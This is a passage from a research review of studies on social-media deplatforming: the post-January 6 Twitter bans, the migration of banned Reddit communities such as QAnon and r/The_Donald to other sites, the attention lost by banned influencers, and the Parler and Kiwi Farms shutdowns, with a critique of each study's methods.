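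These odds ratios compare shares of a conversation, so a community's ratio can rise even if it posts no more than before. Suppose a community posts 100 of the day's 1,000 vaccine tweets. A year later most people have lost interest in the subject, and the community posts 100 out of 350. Its odds ratio is 3.6, almost the same as the influencers'. The large ratios show that right-wing influencers came to occupy more of the vaccine debate on Twitter, but not that anyone saw more misinformation in total.

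The virality figures have a similar weakness. Removing 70,000 accounts cut many people's follower counts, which raises retweets per follower even if retweets stay the same. Broniatowski and colleagues tested for this and found that lost followers did not explain the whole rise. The measure is also an average over all a community's tweets, so it rises if the removed accounts got few retweets.

The researchers say they avoid causal language because reading their numbers as effects of the ban would require assuming that the riot and the vaccine rollout affected sceptical and pro-vaccine communities equally. They argue that an increase in misinformation is still informative, because a policy meant to reduce misinformation has failed if misinformation grows. They think it highly implausible that some other event hid a real benefit, since that event would have had to begin at the right moment,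 affect mainly the sceptics, last for two years and outweigh the benefit.

The vaccine rollout comes close to that description. It started in December 2020, gave sceptics something concrete to oppose, and continued throughout the period. Tweets from before March 2021 would have provided little information for forecasting how people would argue once vaccines were widely available. The study's second analysis, based on Twitter's monthly counts of suspended accounts and deleted tweets, largely agrees with the first. But those counts cover only breaches of the Covid-19 rules, so they can't be used to test the effect of the January sweep. The paper's discussion nevertheless calls deplatforming apparently counterproductive, which is a stronger conclusion than the study's design supports.

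### Why an open network may blunt a ban

Broniatowski and colleagues also theorize that a ban might fail on Twitter because of the platform's architecture, meaning the way it lets information flow between accounts. Reddit is structured like a tree, with posts inside forums and forums inside the site. When Reddit removes a forum, its members lose the place where posts used to reach them. Facebook is also a hierarchy, but with more routes between its layers. Twitter has no hierarchy, because any account can retweet any other.

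On such a network, a banned account's followers are always closely connected to another source. Suppose Twitter bans an influencer, and a commentator in a neighbouring community posts the same article the influencer would have shared. Some of the influencer's former followers still see it because they follow people who retweet the commentator. Their own retweets and Twitter's recommendation system then bring the commentator more followers, an example of displacement.

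The retweet data show that the routes exist. Vaccine-sceptical communities often retweeted one another and had close ties to the American political right. The theory predicts that removals work best on Reddit, less well on Facebook and worst on Twitter. In simulations, the researchers found the same order for Facebook and Twitter, and they cite earlier studies with better results on Reddit and mixed results on Facebook.

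The Arizona suspensions are a good counterexample. Twitter removed eight accounts, and most of the thousands of others that could have continued the campaign by other routes went quiet. An open network lets people get around a ban, but they have to be interested enough to do so. Vaccines stayed in the news for two years, constantly giving sceptics new material, while the Arizona audit was a single local event. Interest in the subject may therefore explain as much as the network's architecture does. Comparing Reddit with Twitter can't separate the two explanations, because the banned communities on each site cared about different things.

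### More partisan, then less

Buntain and Snegovaya (2025), in *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users*, studied ordinary users and politics in general. Around the November 2020 election, they surveyed American Twitter users, who gave their account names and placed themselves on a scale from very liberal to very conservative. The researchers then scored each account's lean daily from the news sites it linked to. The groups' average scores fell in the same order as the users' own placements, from −0.043 for the very liberal to 0.120 for the very conservative.

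The Capitol riot was news on every platform, so the researchers needed a comparison group that had seen the same news without a ban of this size. They searched more than 760,000 Reddit accounts and paired each Twitter user with the account whose daily political lean had been closest during 2020, which produced 762 pairs.

Extremity, the distance from the political centre, rose on Twitter immediately after the ban, and liberals and conservatives moved further apart. Buntain and Snegovaya compare the change to moving from the Washington Post to HuffPost. On Reddit, extremity fell. Twitter users had been growing more extreme throughout 2020, but after this initial rise they drifted towards the centre, and the researchers estimate that they returned to their earlier level within a few weeks. Reddit users showed no such drift.

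Other evidence suggests the reaction was short-lived. Buntain, Innes and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Platform Reactions to the Post-January 6 Deplatforming*, found that hate speech on Twitter spiked in the week after the riot and was 10–15% above its December level for the next two months.

The size of the immediate rise in extremity is doubtful, however. The estimate is 0.031, but the published equation counts time from January 2020 instead of from the ban. In that form, the rise on 8 January equals

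0.031 − 0.030 × T

where T is the time that had passed by then. The paper describes T as a number of days, but coefficients this large make sense only if the authors rescaled it. If the two years of data run from 0 to 1, the rise was about 0.016, half the stated estimate. If T is in years, there was almost no rise at all. The drift towards the centre doesn't depend on this choice.

That drift could partly reflect who stopped posting. By April 2022, 443 of the 1,778 accounts had disappeared or had posted nothing since the start of 2021, and these were more likely to belong to conservatives. The main analysis leaves them out, but it includes any account that posted at some point in 2021 and still existed the following spring. A very partisan user who stopped posting in March would make the January average more extreme but be missing from later months, so the average would move towards the centre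 even if nobody's views had softened.

Few of the respondents seem to have advertised a move to another platform. Sixteen accounts had linked to Gab, Parler or the video site BitChute before the ban, and 23 did so afterwards, but only two of those 23 did so more than ten times.

### How far the studies conflict

| | McCabe and colleagues | Broniatowski and colleagues | Buntain and Snegovaya |
|---|---|---|---|
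| Population | Over 500,000 US users matched to voter records | 6.7 million accounts, including organisations and bots | 793 US survey respondents who shared news in both years |
| Topic | Misinformation on any subject | Covid-19 vaccines | News and politics |
| Main outcome | Misinformation links shared | Share of tweets, retweets per follower, quality of links | Partisan lean of news links |
| Time span | June 2020–February 2021 | February 2020–December 2022 | January 2020–December 2021 |

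Followers of banned accounts shared less misinformation, while communities close to those accounts gained ground. This is the sharpest apparent contradiction, but the findings can both be true because the decline among followers appeared within weeks, whereas the gains among influencers and commentators are averages over the 21 months from March 2021. Right-wing users may also have switched topics. If someone posted ten tweets a day about election fraud in 2020 and ten about vaccines in 2021, their activity didn't change, but their tweets would look like new growth in a collection of vaccine tweets.

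The findings on quality are also compatible, because McCabe and colleagues counted links to misinformation sites, whereas Broniatowski and colleagues averaged the quality of all links. Suppose a community goes from 100 links a day, 20 of them to misinformation sites, to 50 links a day, 15 of them to misinformation sites. The number of misinformation links has fallen by a quarter, but average quality is worse because their share has risen from 20% to 30%.

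Whether a study found that people left Twitter depends on whom it sampled. The 450 or so QAnon sharers who disappeared from the voter-matched panel made up less than 0.1% of it. A loss that small would not show up in any average for ordinary users, so it is consistent with *Deplatforming Donald Trump influences platform migration between Twitter and alternative sites* (Wei and Yang, 2025), which used the browsing records of 12,400 Americans and found no immediate change in Twitter use after Trump's ban. If QAnon sharers were as rare among the survey respondents as in the panel, the 1,778 accounts would have included about two. The survey can show how the general public on Twitter reacted, but it provides almost no evidence about a conspiracy community.

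The findings on long-run effects still conflict. The survey respondents moved towards the centre during 2021, while right-wing communities linked to worse sources and gained retweets per follower into late 2022. This may be partly because Buntain and Snegovaya excluded anyone with more than 10,000 followers and could not include people who joined after their survey. Their sample would therefore miss most of the influencers whose virality grew. Ordinary users may have become more moderate while a few large accounts, some of them new, found a bigger audience for vaccine scepticism.

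There is good evidence that the ban reduced misinformation on Twitter for at least several weeks. None of the studies shows whether the reduction lasted, because the only one that measured total misinformation ends in February 2021.

### Data that would decide between them

The simplest step would be to extend the voter-matched panel to the end of 2022 and count misinformation links on every subject. If followers of banned accounts were still sharing fewer of these links, the growth in vaccine scepticism would mostly reflect a change of topic or of proportions. If their sharing had returned to its old level, the ban would have reduced it only temporarily. Researchers would need raw counts as well as proportions, and would have to track new and old accounts separately to tell whether new accounts had replaced the banned ones or existing accounts had grown.

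Counting views would be better still, since a link that nobody sees does little harm, but only the company has complete records of what appeared on users' screens.

Neither would separate the ban's effects from the riot's. To do that, researchers would need Twitter's enforcement records. Twitter must have used some rule to choose which 70,000 accounts to ban in a few days, and some accounts must have narrowly escaped. Researchers could compare followers of accounts just above the threshold for a ban with followers of accounts just below it. Both groups experienced the same riot, news and new limits on retweets, so if the first group shared less misinformation afterwards than the second, the ban would be the likely reason. This design is also a regression discontinuity, but its cut-off is the enforcement threshold instead of a date.

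The effect of Trump's return is also hard to isolate, because Twitter made another change in the same week. It reinstated his account on 19 November 2022 and stopped enforcing its Covid-19 rules four days later. After his return, his community's share of vaccine tweets rose above the forecast, with an odds ratio of 1.85. Outside researchers would struggle to repeat any of these studies now, because the studies relied on cheap or free access to tweets. By 2024, according to Northeastern University, access could cost tens of thousands of dollars a month.

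## Where banned communities go

To tell whether people who stop posting on one site have moved to another, researchers have to recognise them on both. Most have studied forums that Reddit closed while leaving the members' accounts open.

### Recognising people by their usernames

Researchers usually track users across platforms by matching identical usernames. This is more reliable than it sounds, because people who want old contacts to find them have a reason to keep their names. When r/The_Donald, a large forum of Trump supporters, moved to its own website, thedonald.win, the new site let people reserve their Reddit names.

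False matches, in which two people happen to use the same name, seem uncommon. Monti and colleagues compared the wording of comments posted under the same name on Reddit and Voat, and found them much more alike than comments from randomly paired users. *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* matched verified accounts on Gettr, a Twitter clone, with accounts on Twitter, and a manual check found that 95% of the matches were correct.

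Missed matches are a bigger problem. Nobody can count the people who pick new names, and those who keep their old ones tend to have been more active, so studies of matched users largely describe enthusiasts. In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2021) matched 8,651 people from r/The_Donald to thedonald.win, about 20% of the new site's users. They matched another 286 from r/Incels, a forum for men who call themselves involuntary celibates, to its successor, incels.co, about 13% of that site's users. In the 120 days before the move, matched users of r/The_Donald had posted an average of 127 times each, compared with 37 for all its users. In r/Incels, the averages were 320 and 20.

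Username matching also misses people who read without posting and people who move to a site the researchers didn't examine. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media*, a study of Parler's closure, notes that counting posts on one or two sites tends to underestimate fringe activity after a ban, because users scatter across sites.

### QAnon and r/FatPeopleHate on Voat

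Monti and colleagues compared two Reddit forums, some of whose members moved to Voat. Reddit closed r/FatPeopleHate, which mocked overweight people, in June 2015 and r/GreatAwakening in September 2018.

The researchers defined a forum's members as everyone who had posted or commented there in the six months before its ban. r/GreatAwakening had 24,569 members, and 14,243 of them posted somewhere on Reddit in the six months after the ban.

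The number who joined Voat is an estimate. In a preprint from March 2023, Monti and colleagues counted new users in Voat's v/GreatAwakening forum during those six months and subtracted the number who would have arrived at the earlier rate. They assumed the remaining 12,049 came from the Reddit forum. To estimate how many people used both sites, they checked 1,315 users with the same name in both forums. Of these, 59% were still active on Reddit, and they applied that figure to all the arrivals.

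Let N be the number of members, S the number still active on Reddit, V the number of arrivals on Voat, and ρ the proportion of arrivals still active on Reddit. Then:

stayed and joined Voat = ρV

stayed only = S − ρV

left for Voat = (1 − ρ)V

left for neither = N − S − (1 − ρ)V

In r/GreatAwakening, 12,049 members joined Voat, and 59% of them, about 7,109 people, also stayed on Reddit. This group made up 29% of all members. A total of 14,243 members stayed on Reddit, so 7,134 (29%) stayed on Reddit only. Another 4,940 (20%) left Reddit for Voat, and the remaining 5,386 (22%) left Reddit without joining Voat.

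The published version, from October 2023, also includes people who joined v/theAwakening, another QAnon forum on Voat. That raises the estimated number of arrivals to 17,855 and changes the result considerably.

| | r/GreatAwakening (one Voat forum) | r/GreatAwakening (two Voat forums) | r/FatPeopleHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 24,569 | 24,569 | 70,739 |
| Still active on Reddit | 14,243 | 14,243 | 56,918 |
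| Estimated arrivals on Voat | 12,049 | 17,855 | 13,342 |
| Stayed and joined Voat | 29% | 41% | 15% |
| Stayed only | 29% | 17% | 65% |
| Left for Voat | 20% | 32% | 4% |
| Left for neither | 22% | 10% | 16% |

The published paper still gives ρ as 0.59, but its percentages fit a value of about 0.56.

In both versions, 42% of r/GreatAwakening's members stopped posting on Reddit, compared with 20% of r/FatPeopleHate's. This is the most reliable result because it requires no data from Voat. The estimates of how many joined Voat are probably too high. r/GreatAwakening had more than 71,000 subscribers, most of whom never posted and so don't count as members. But a subscriber who started posting on Voat would still count as an arrival, as would someone who had never used Reddit. Only 1,341 of the 17,855 arrivals, or 7.5%, had a name that also appeared in the Reddit forum. If half the arrivals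 were not former members, the proportion of members who left for Voat would be 16% instead of 32%.

The other results come only from matched users. QAnon followers who had left Reddit posted on Voat about 16 times a month, nearly as often as they had on Reddit. Those who used both sites posted on Voat about 13 times a month. People who had left Reddit after the r/FatPeopleHate ban posted much less on Voat than they had before.

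Toxic comments became more common in both communities. In the published version, the toxic proportion rose from 21% on Reddit to 30% on Voat for QAnon and from 29% to 36% for r/FatPeopleHate. In the preprint, it rose from 28% to 36% for QAnon and from 25% to 35% for r/FatPeopleHate. The increase was therefore larger for QAnon in the published version but larger for r/FatPeopleHate in the preprint. The classifier also labels vulgar language as toxic even when it isn't aimed at anyone, so part of the rise may be ordinary swearing on a site that allowed it.

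Monti and colleagues also tested whether users reconnected with the same people after moving from Reddit to Voat. They linked two users if both had commented on the same post, then counted how many of the Reddit links reappeared on Voat. For QAnon, 16.7% did, compared with 9.4% for r/FatPeopleHate. Some links would reappear by chance because people in a busy forum often comment on the same posts, so the researchers estimated the chance level by repeatedly shuffling which posts each person had commented on. QAnon's figure was 6.6 standard deviations above that level. The figure for r/FatPeopleHate was less than one standard deviation above it, so there is no good evidence that its members rebuilt any ties.

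### Whether conspiracy communities are more resilient

Monti and colleagues conclude that the conspiracy community was more resilient, perhaps because its beliefs were part of members' identity and gave them many subtopics to work on together. QAnon did hold together better after its ban, but it is much less clear that this was because it was a conspiracy community.

The researchers acknowledge that Voat was very different when Reddit banned r/FatPeopleHate in 2015 and r/GreatAwakening in 2018. In 2015 it was a year-old site with few users, and the new arrivals crashed its servers. By 2018 it had several QAnon forums. Ahmed (2026), in *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response*, counted posts and comments in the corresponding Voat forums for 90 days before and after each ban. They rose from 180 to 46,750 for r/FatPeopleHate and from 3,727 to 36,051 for r/GreatAwakening. QAnon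 followers could join an active forum, while r/FatPeopleHate's members had to build one almost from nothing. The r/FatPeopleHate members still posted and commented more, although their subreddit had been nearly three times as large.

QAnon followers had also been through an earlier ban. *Waiting for Q* (Papasavva and Mariconti, 2023) describes how Reddit closed another QAnon forum, r/CBTS_Stream, in March 2018. Its users mostly moved to r/GreatAwakening, where activity grew tenfold by August. After Reddit closed that forum too, "Q", the anonymous author whose posts the movement follows, told people to use a new Voat forum, v/QRVoat. It averaged more than 2,300 comments a day, over twice as many as v/GreatAwakening. Monti and colleagues left v/QRVoat out, so they missed anyone who went only there. r/FatPeopleHate had no comparable figure to direct its members to a new forum.

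Even the difference in how many people left Reddit may be due to how they had used the site before the bans. Papasavva and Mariconti cite earlier research showing that most early QAnon users became active on Reddit only after the theory appeared. Someone who joined Reddit for QAnon loses little by leaving when its forum closes, whereas a member of r/FatPeopleHate may have used Reddit for many other things.

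The two groups also had different options on Reddit. About 70% of the remaining QAnon users posted in r/The_Donald after the ban, and 38% posted in r/conspiracy. Members of r/FatPeopleHate tried to create at least 99 replacement forums, but Reddit quickly closed them. Only 6% posted in r/fatlogic, a forum on a similar topic that Reddit allowed. QAnon followers left Reddit more often even though they had more places to go there, which is some evidence of greater attachment.

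With only two communities, researchers can't separate the effect of conspiracy beliefs from the effects of timing, leadership and experience. A fair test would need several communities of each kind that moved to the same site at about the same time.

### The condition of the receiving site

In *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities*, Tomašević, Vranić and colleagues (2025) studied users who were already on Voat for other reasons, a group that research on banned communities usually ignores. They analysed six general forums, on subjects such as gaming, technology and funny pictures, from Voat's launch until it closed in December 2020.

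After the 2015 bans, newcomers overwhelmed these forums. Regularly active users peaked at 11,267 in July 2015, then fell to between 2,000 and 3,000. Newcomers mostly replied to one another and ignored the established users. The QAnon followers who came in 2018 had less effect on the general forums because most went to forums of their own.

Average toxicity in the six forums doubled, from about 0.12 in late 2015 to 0.24 in mid-2018 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the equivalent Reddit forums changed little. Newcomers caused this increase through their numbers rather than their connections. In most months, fewer than 5% of them were as well connected as the top tenth of established users.

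Tomašević and colleagues could not follow individuals from Reddit, so they counted anyone who started using a forum after a ban as a newcomer. The rise in toxicity was also gradual and did not coincide with any particular ban. An unmoderated site would probably attract hostile users anyway. The study is better evidence that conditions on a new site affect how displaced communities spread than of how much harm the bans caused there.

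It also shows that a community can keep its members and still lose much of its reach. The six Reddit forums had 158 times as much activity as their Voat counterparts. About 250,000 people a month took part in Reddit's r/funny, compared with about 43,000 in Voat's v/funny over its entire existence. A QAnon follower who posted as often on Voat as on Reddit therefore had far fewer outsiders to persuade.

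### Talk of moving

A researcher without usernames might instead look for posts in which people discuss moving. Ahmed tested this by comparing an automatic search for phrases about migration with a person's reading of 609 Voat posts and comments. Only 20% of the items the search flagged were about moving, and it found 13% of all the items about moving.

Even accurate counts of posts about moving would be misleading. After the r/FatPeopleHate ban, the proportion of posts about moving to Voat fell from 3.8% to 0.6%, but their number rose from about 7 to about 260 because overall activity grew about 260-fold. Most of the newcomers were posting about the forum's usual topics. For QAnon, the proportion rose from 0.1% to 0.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance, while activity grew nearly tenfold.

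### Smaller communities, one of them more toxic

r/The_Donald and r/Incels moved to websites that their own leaders set up. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compared each community's activity on Reddit in the 120 days before its move with its activity on the new site in the 120 days after. They used an interrupted time series and left out the 15 days on either side of the move, when activity was erratic.

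| Change at the move | r/The_Donald | r/Incels |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | −14,416 (−55%) | −2,651 (−73%) |
| Active users per day | −4,774 (−65%) | −777 (−116%) |
| Newcomers per day | −78 (−30%) | −215 (−150%) |
| Daily posts per active user | +1.1 (+31%) | +7.4 (+123%) |

Each percentage is the change divided by the average for the 120 days before the move. Two of the falls exceed 100% because r/Incels was growing fast. By the day of its ban it was well above that average, so it could fall by more than the average itself.

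Both communities shrank after they moved, but the average number of posts per user rose. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues attribute the rise to casual members dropping out, rather than to the ban energising those who stayed. The users they matched across platforms had been unusually active on Reddit and posted less after they moved. In r/The_Donald, the typical matched user's posting fell by about 43%.

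The most active quarter of r/The_Donald's matched users cut their posting to about 25% of its former level, which the researchers take as evidence against an energized core. But the least active quarter doubled their posting, which suggests that the selection effect behind Jhaver and colleagues' supporter figures also affects these results.

Toxicity rose in r/The_Donald's community but didn't change significantly in r/Incels'. Among posts that mentioned r/The_Donald's favourite targets, such as Democrats and leftists, the toxic proportion rose by 0.9 percentage points, or 42% of its earlier average. Matched users became more toxic too, so the rise wasn't only due to milder members leaving. The rise also held when the researchers excluded the weeks after the murder of George Floyd in May 2020, when activity surged.

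A community that becomes smaller and more toxic can still produce fewer toxic posts. If posts fall by 55% and the proportion that are toxic rises by 42%, the number of toxic posts falls to 0.45 × 1.42, or 64%, of what it was. This is a rough calculation, since the 42% applies to posts about certain targets. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues say nobody knows whether this trade-off is worthwhile, because the link between toxic posts and offline harm is unclear.

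These results slightly support the idea that conspiracy communities are resilient. r/The_Donald, where members spread theories such as Pizzagate, kept more of its posting activity than r/Incels did. But its moderators had opened their website in 2019 and advertised it at the top of the forum. Reddit didn't stop most members from posting until months later, in February 2020. Many members of r/Incels had an easier alternative because r/Braincels remained open on Reddit.

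### From Voat to Poal

QAnon followers had to move again in December 2020, when Voat ran out of money and shut down. Its co-founder announced the closure four days in advance, and many users suggested moving to Poal, a similar site. The number of people starting discussions in Poal's QAnon forums rose from about 5 a day to about 240.

Papasavva and Mariconti report in their abstract that roughly half of Voat's QAnon users moved to Poal, compared with 9.7% who had moved from Reddit to Voat. They infer that a short warning helps a community coordinate, but their figures don't support this. They found 862 names on both Voat and Poal, which is 43% of Poal's QAnon users but only about 6% of Voat's. The 9.7% is likewise a share of Voat's users, not Reddit's. Measured against the site that people were leaving, about 4% of names reappeared after the move to Voat and about 6% after the move to Poal,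 so the advantage of a warning almost disappears.

The QAnon community got smaller with each move. The researchers counted about 31,700 QAnon users on Reddit, 13,300 on Voat and 2,000 on Poal. Part of the last drop must have had other causes. Followers could choose from several other sites by then, including one devoted to QAnon, and Trump's departure from office in January 2021 contradicted the movement's main prediction.

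### People who can use both sites

The Gettr study compared 454 verified users whom Twitter had banned with 1,588 who still had Twitter accounts. On an average day, 53% of the banned users were active on Gettr, compared with 10% of the others, 69% of whom were active on Twitter. The two groups posted about similar subjects to the same audience, so the main difference was whether they could still use Twitter.

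The podcaster Joe Rogan joined Gettr in January 2022, bringing a wave of new users, and left ten days later after criticising the site. Many users then stopped using Gettr, including some who had been there since it opened, but banned users who had joined at the opening did not leave any faster than before.

The study includes only people who joined Gettr, became verified and kept their Twitter name, so these figures don't show that half of all banned users carry on elsewhere. The researchers also couldn't read the banned users' old tweets, so they don't know whether these people had always posted more. Gettr's audience was small. About 785,000 people had ever posted there, and about 4% of them, or at most about 31,000, were active on an average day.

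Banned users posted no more toxic material on Gettr than users who hadn't been banned, and neither group became meaningfully more toxic over time. People with accounts on both sites were more toxic on Twitter, especially when they mentioned political opponents, few of whom used Gettr. This differs from the rise in toxicity on Voat and thedonald.win, and suggests that fringe platforms don't all affect their users the same way.

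Using two sites at once is common. Under either estimate for r/GreatAwakening, more members used both Reddit and Voat than left one for the other. In *Navigating Early-Stage Migration*, Rastogi, Hill and Kogan (2025) tracked QAnon followers on Twitter, Parler and Dotwin in the months before the Capitol riot and also found that they used several platforms at once instead of moving from one to the next. A platform that bans a community may therefore still have many of its members.

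### Those who stay on Reddit

Early evidence about members who stay on a platform after a ban was encouraging. *You can't stay here*, by Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, studied Reddit's 2015 bans of r/FatPeopleHate and a racist forum, using more than 100 million posts and comments. Some members left Reddit, and those who stayed used far less hate speech. Hate speech did not increase in the forums they moved to, so the members seem to have adapted to their new surroundings.

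Later bans had less encouraging results. In *Spillover of Antisocial Behavior from Fringe Platforms*, Russo, Verginer and colleagues (2022) studied r/The_Donald, r/Incels and r/GenderCritical, a forum opposed to transgender people's claims about gender. They identified 1,478 members who posted on both Reddit and their forum's successor site after the ban. They matched each one with a member who had behaved similarly before the ban but posted only on Reddit, then compared the two groups using difference-in-differences.

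Both groups became more toxic on Reddit after the bans. This doesn't necessarily contradict Chandrasekharan and colleagues, because people can use fewer slurs and still be ruder. Toxicity rose more among people who also used the successor site, by an extra 23% for r/The_Donald, 41% for r/GenderCritical and 20% for r/Incels. They also spent more of their time in forums similar to the banned one. For r/The_Donald's members, the share of Reddit posts made in these forums rose from about 9% to 19%.

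Russo and colleagues conclude that people bring hostility back from the fringe site. The timing fits, because 84% of those who used both sites first posted on the fringe site between 8 and 12 weeks after the ban, and the gap between the groups widened faster after about eight weeks. But people chose whether to join, and someone who was getting angrier about the ban might both seek out the fringe site and become ruder on Reddit. Pairing people on their earlier behaviour can't rule that out. The evidence is also uneven, because the researchers found no sign that the gap in toxicity kept widening from week to week for r/Incels' members.

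The people involved made up about 2% of the roughly 70,000 active members of the three forums. The true figure is higher, because anyone who changed their username was counted as a Reddit-only user. This miscounting would also make the difference between the groups look smaller than it is.

The most useful result for a platform may be the exception, r/GenderCritical. Members who joined its successor site did not shift towards similar Reddit forums more than their counterparts did. Russo and colleagues suggest that few similar forums were left to join, because Reddit closed about 2,000 forums at the same time, including two closely related ones. That fits Thomas and Wahedi's explanation for Facebook's results, that removing a hate organisation's leaders all at once left members with nobody to regroup around.

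## Attention and browsing across the whole web

Post counts from one or two sites can't measure how much reach a banned person or community keeps, because they leave out people who read without posting and people who move elsewhere. Google searches and Wikipedia page views reflect interest in a person across the whole web. Browsing panels, whose members let a company track the sites they visit, also include people who only read. Both sources cover far more of the web than a pair of forums, but neither shows what people saw once they reached a site.

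### Searches for banned influencers

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used searches and page views to study 165 bans of 101 influencers by Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube between 2016 and 2021. They found the bans by looking for phrases such as "banned from" in Reddit post titles, then confirmed each one, mostly from news reports. Platforms had imposed 116 of the bans for hate, harassment or incitement and 23 for misinformation or manipulating the platform. The other 26 had different or unclear reasons.

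The comparison group was influencers whom platforms banned later. For Jayda Fransen, a British far-right activist, it included Tom Fitton, an American conservative activist banned many months after her. People who eventually get banned are probably more like one another than like other public figures.

Attention jumped in the month of the ban and then declined. After 12 months, it was 63% lower on Google than expected from the comparison group, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) of 46% to 75%. On Wikipedia it was 43% lower (24% to 57%). These figures come from a January 2024 preprint, and the version Horta Ribeiro and colleagues published in May 2025 has the same estimates and intervals. The model uses logarithms, so the figures describe the typical influencer's proportional loss and aren't dominated by a few very famous people.

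The researchers regard their estimates as a minimum because the scandal behind a ban attracts attention, which should hide part of the fall. That is plausible for the first few months, but over a year a scandal can also make someone less prominent, for example if they lose a job or a publisher. The comparison group could also make the estimates too high. Its members were later banned themselves, and if some were becoming better known, the banned group's decline would look steeper than it was. Attention to the two groups moved in parallel until just before the bans, which makes a large difference of this kind less likely.

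### Larger losses for famous figures

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues ranked the influencers by the attention they received a year before their bans, and found that bans reduced attention to the top third significantly more than to the rest. The top third averaged 12,977 Wikipedia page views a day, and the rest averaged 100. This result is relevant to a platform deciding whether to remove a community's hubs, because those people already have a lot of attention.

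It is easy to come away from the preprint believing the opposite. Its introduction describes the effect for high-attention figures as "roughly 60% lower" than for the others, and Hendrix (2024), in *Deplatforming Reduces Overall Attention to Online Figures*, concluded that bans have less effect on more famous people. But the 60% is an additional loss of attention. In simplified form, the model is:

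attention after the ban ÷ attention expected without it = e^(δ + γF)

Here δ is the effect of a ban on a lesser-known figure, F is 1 for the top third and 0 for everyone else, and γ is the difference in effect between the two groups. On Google, e^γ was about 0.41, so the proportion of expected attention that famous figures kept was about 59% smaller than the proportion lesser-known figures kept. On Wikipedia, it was 34% smaller. An e^γ greater than 1 would have meant that bans worked less well on famous figures. The preprint's results section and Horta Ribeiro's doctoral thesis, *Content Moderation in Online Platforms* (2024), both describe the effect on high-attention figures as "significantly stronger".

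As a rough estimate of the gap, if a third of the bans involved famous figures and the same ratio held after 12 months, the average fall of 63% on Google would mean falls of about 80% for famous figures and 50% for the others. On Wikipedia, the falls would be about 57% and 35%.

Some of the gap may have causes other than bans. People picked for being unusually prominent in one month tend to be less prominent later. To reduce this problem, the researchers ranked influencers 12 months before the ban and measured the fall from three months before it, when most of the natural decline should already have happened. But fame can fade over longer periods than that. A page with 100 views a day may also have less room to fall, since some visitors arrive through links from other articles.

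Even so, this is the best evidence that banning a prominent person works at least as well as banning an obscure one. But it concerns attention to the person, and a conspiracy theory can persist after interest in its promoter fades.

### Misinformation and temporary bans

Attention to people banned for misinformation or manipulation fell by a further 60% on Google and 49% on Wikipedia, compared with people banned for unclear or less common reasons. This category is the closest the study comes to conspiracy theories, but it contains only 23 bans, and the interval for the Google figure runs from 8% to 82%. Some conspiracy theorists will also have been banned for harassment or hate, which puts them in another category.

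The published version also reports that bans from several platforms reduce attention further. This finding makes it more likely that bans from other platforms contributed to Alex Jones's decline on Twitter.

Temporary bans also reduced attention. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found no significant difference in effect between the 55 temporary bans and the 110 permanent ones, and they consider this their most useful result for platforms. They suggest that people who get their accounts back may behave more carefully to avoid a harsher penalty.

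The study could easily have missed a large difference between temporary and permanent bans. On Google, the interval for attention after a temporary ban runs from about half to more than twice the attention after a permanent one. Week-long and months-long bans both count as temporary, so platforms can't use the result to decide how long a ban should last. The 165 bans also involved only 101 people, so the year after someone's temporary ban may include another ban.

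### What searches miss

Committed followers of Alex Jones have little reason to search for his name, because they can go straight to his website or Telegram channel, and Google's search figures don't count those visits. Jones could therefore lose most of his searches and keep most of his devoted audience. Journalists, critics and people who have just heard about a scandal also search for him, so a fall in searches doesn't necessarily mean a fall in approval.

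Google and Wikipedia don't provide fully independent confirmation of each other, since many of Wikipedia's readers arrive from Google. The study also covers only people prominent enough to have usable data from both, and the researchers dropped 35 influencers and organisations because the data was missing or too noisy. An anonymous account that was important within QAnon but unknown outside it would not appear. The study's reliance on Reddit also favours bans that interested English speakers.

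### Closing Parler

Browsing records can show whether committed users continue on other sites. Amazon stopped hosting Parler on 11 January 2021, and the site was offline until it found a new host on 25 February. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users’ activity on fringe social media* uses two panels run by the Nielsen Company, which pays people to let it track their devices. One panel covered 76,677 Americans on computers, and the other covered 36,028 on phones.

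The share of phone users who visited Parler on a given day rose from at most 0.25% in October 2020 to 1.5% in the week after the presidential election and 3.5% after the Capitol riot. When Parler closed, use of other fringe platforms such as Gab and Rumble rose enough that total fringe use was higher during the shutdown than before it.

That total includes people who had never used Parler and may have become interested in Gab because of the news. The researchers therefore used difference-in-differences to compare 344 people who had spent more than three minutes on Parler in December with 652 similar people who had used other fringe sites but hardly used Parler. The table shows how much the closure changed a Parler user's chance of visiting each type of site on a given day, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

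| Type of site | Computers (percentage points) | Phones (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Parler | −7.4 (−10.4 to −4.4) | −17.6 (−21.7 to −13.5) |
| Other fringe sites | +10.9 (about 6 to 16) | +15.9 (10.2 to 21.7) |
| All fringe sites, including Parler | Small, not significant | Small, not significant |

The first two rows don't add up to the third because someone who visits both Parler and Gab in a day counts only once in the total. Horta Ribeiro's thesis reports similar results for the time people spent on these sites, so Parler users weren't just visiting Gab briefly. Their use of mainstream sites such as YouTube and Twitter didn't change significantly.

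Migration (M) replaced roughly all the reach that the closure removed. The study may even understate migration. The comparison group was already using sites like Gab, and thousands of new arrivals could have made those sites more interesting. Any extra visits by the comparison group would reduce the measured gap between the two groups.

The study covers only six weeks of unusual political turmoil, and visiting Gab doesn't necessarily replace what someone did on Parler. For example, a person with a large following on Parler might have had to start again with a small one. The panels show that the audience for fringe sites survived, but they don't show whether each speaker kept their share of it.

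### Kiwi Farms

Activity fell more on Kiwi Farms, the harassment forum that Vu and colleagues studied, than among Parler's users, even though the forum came back. In August 2022 one of its members falsely told police in Canada that a transgender activist had committed murders, and armed officers went to her home. She started a campaign on Twitter to make technology companies drop the forum.

On 3 September, Cloudflare stopped protecting the forum from attacks that flood a site with traffic. The forum switched to a Russian competitor, which dropped it two days later, and then to a third company, which dropped it on 15 September. It went offline for about a week that month and again in late October, after a major network operator blocked it. By 30 October it was back and mostly stable.

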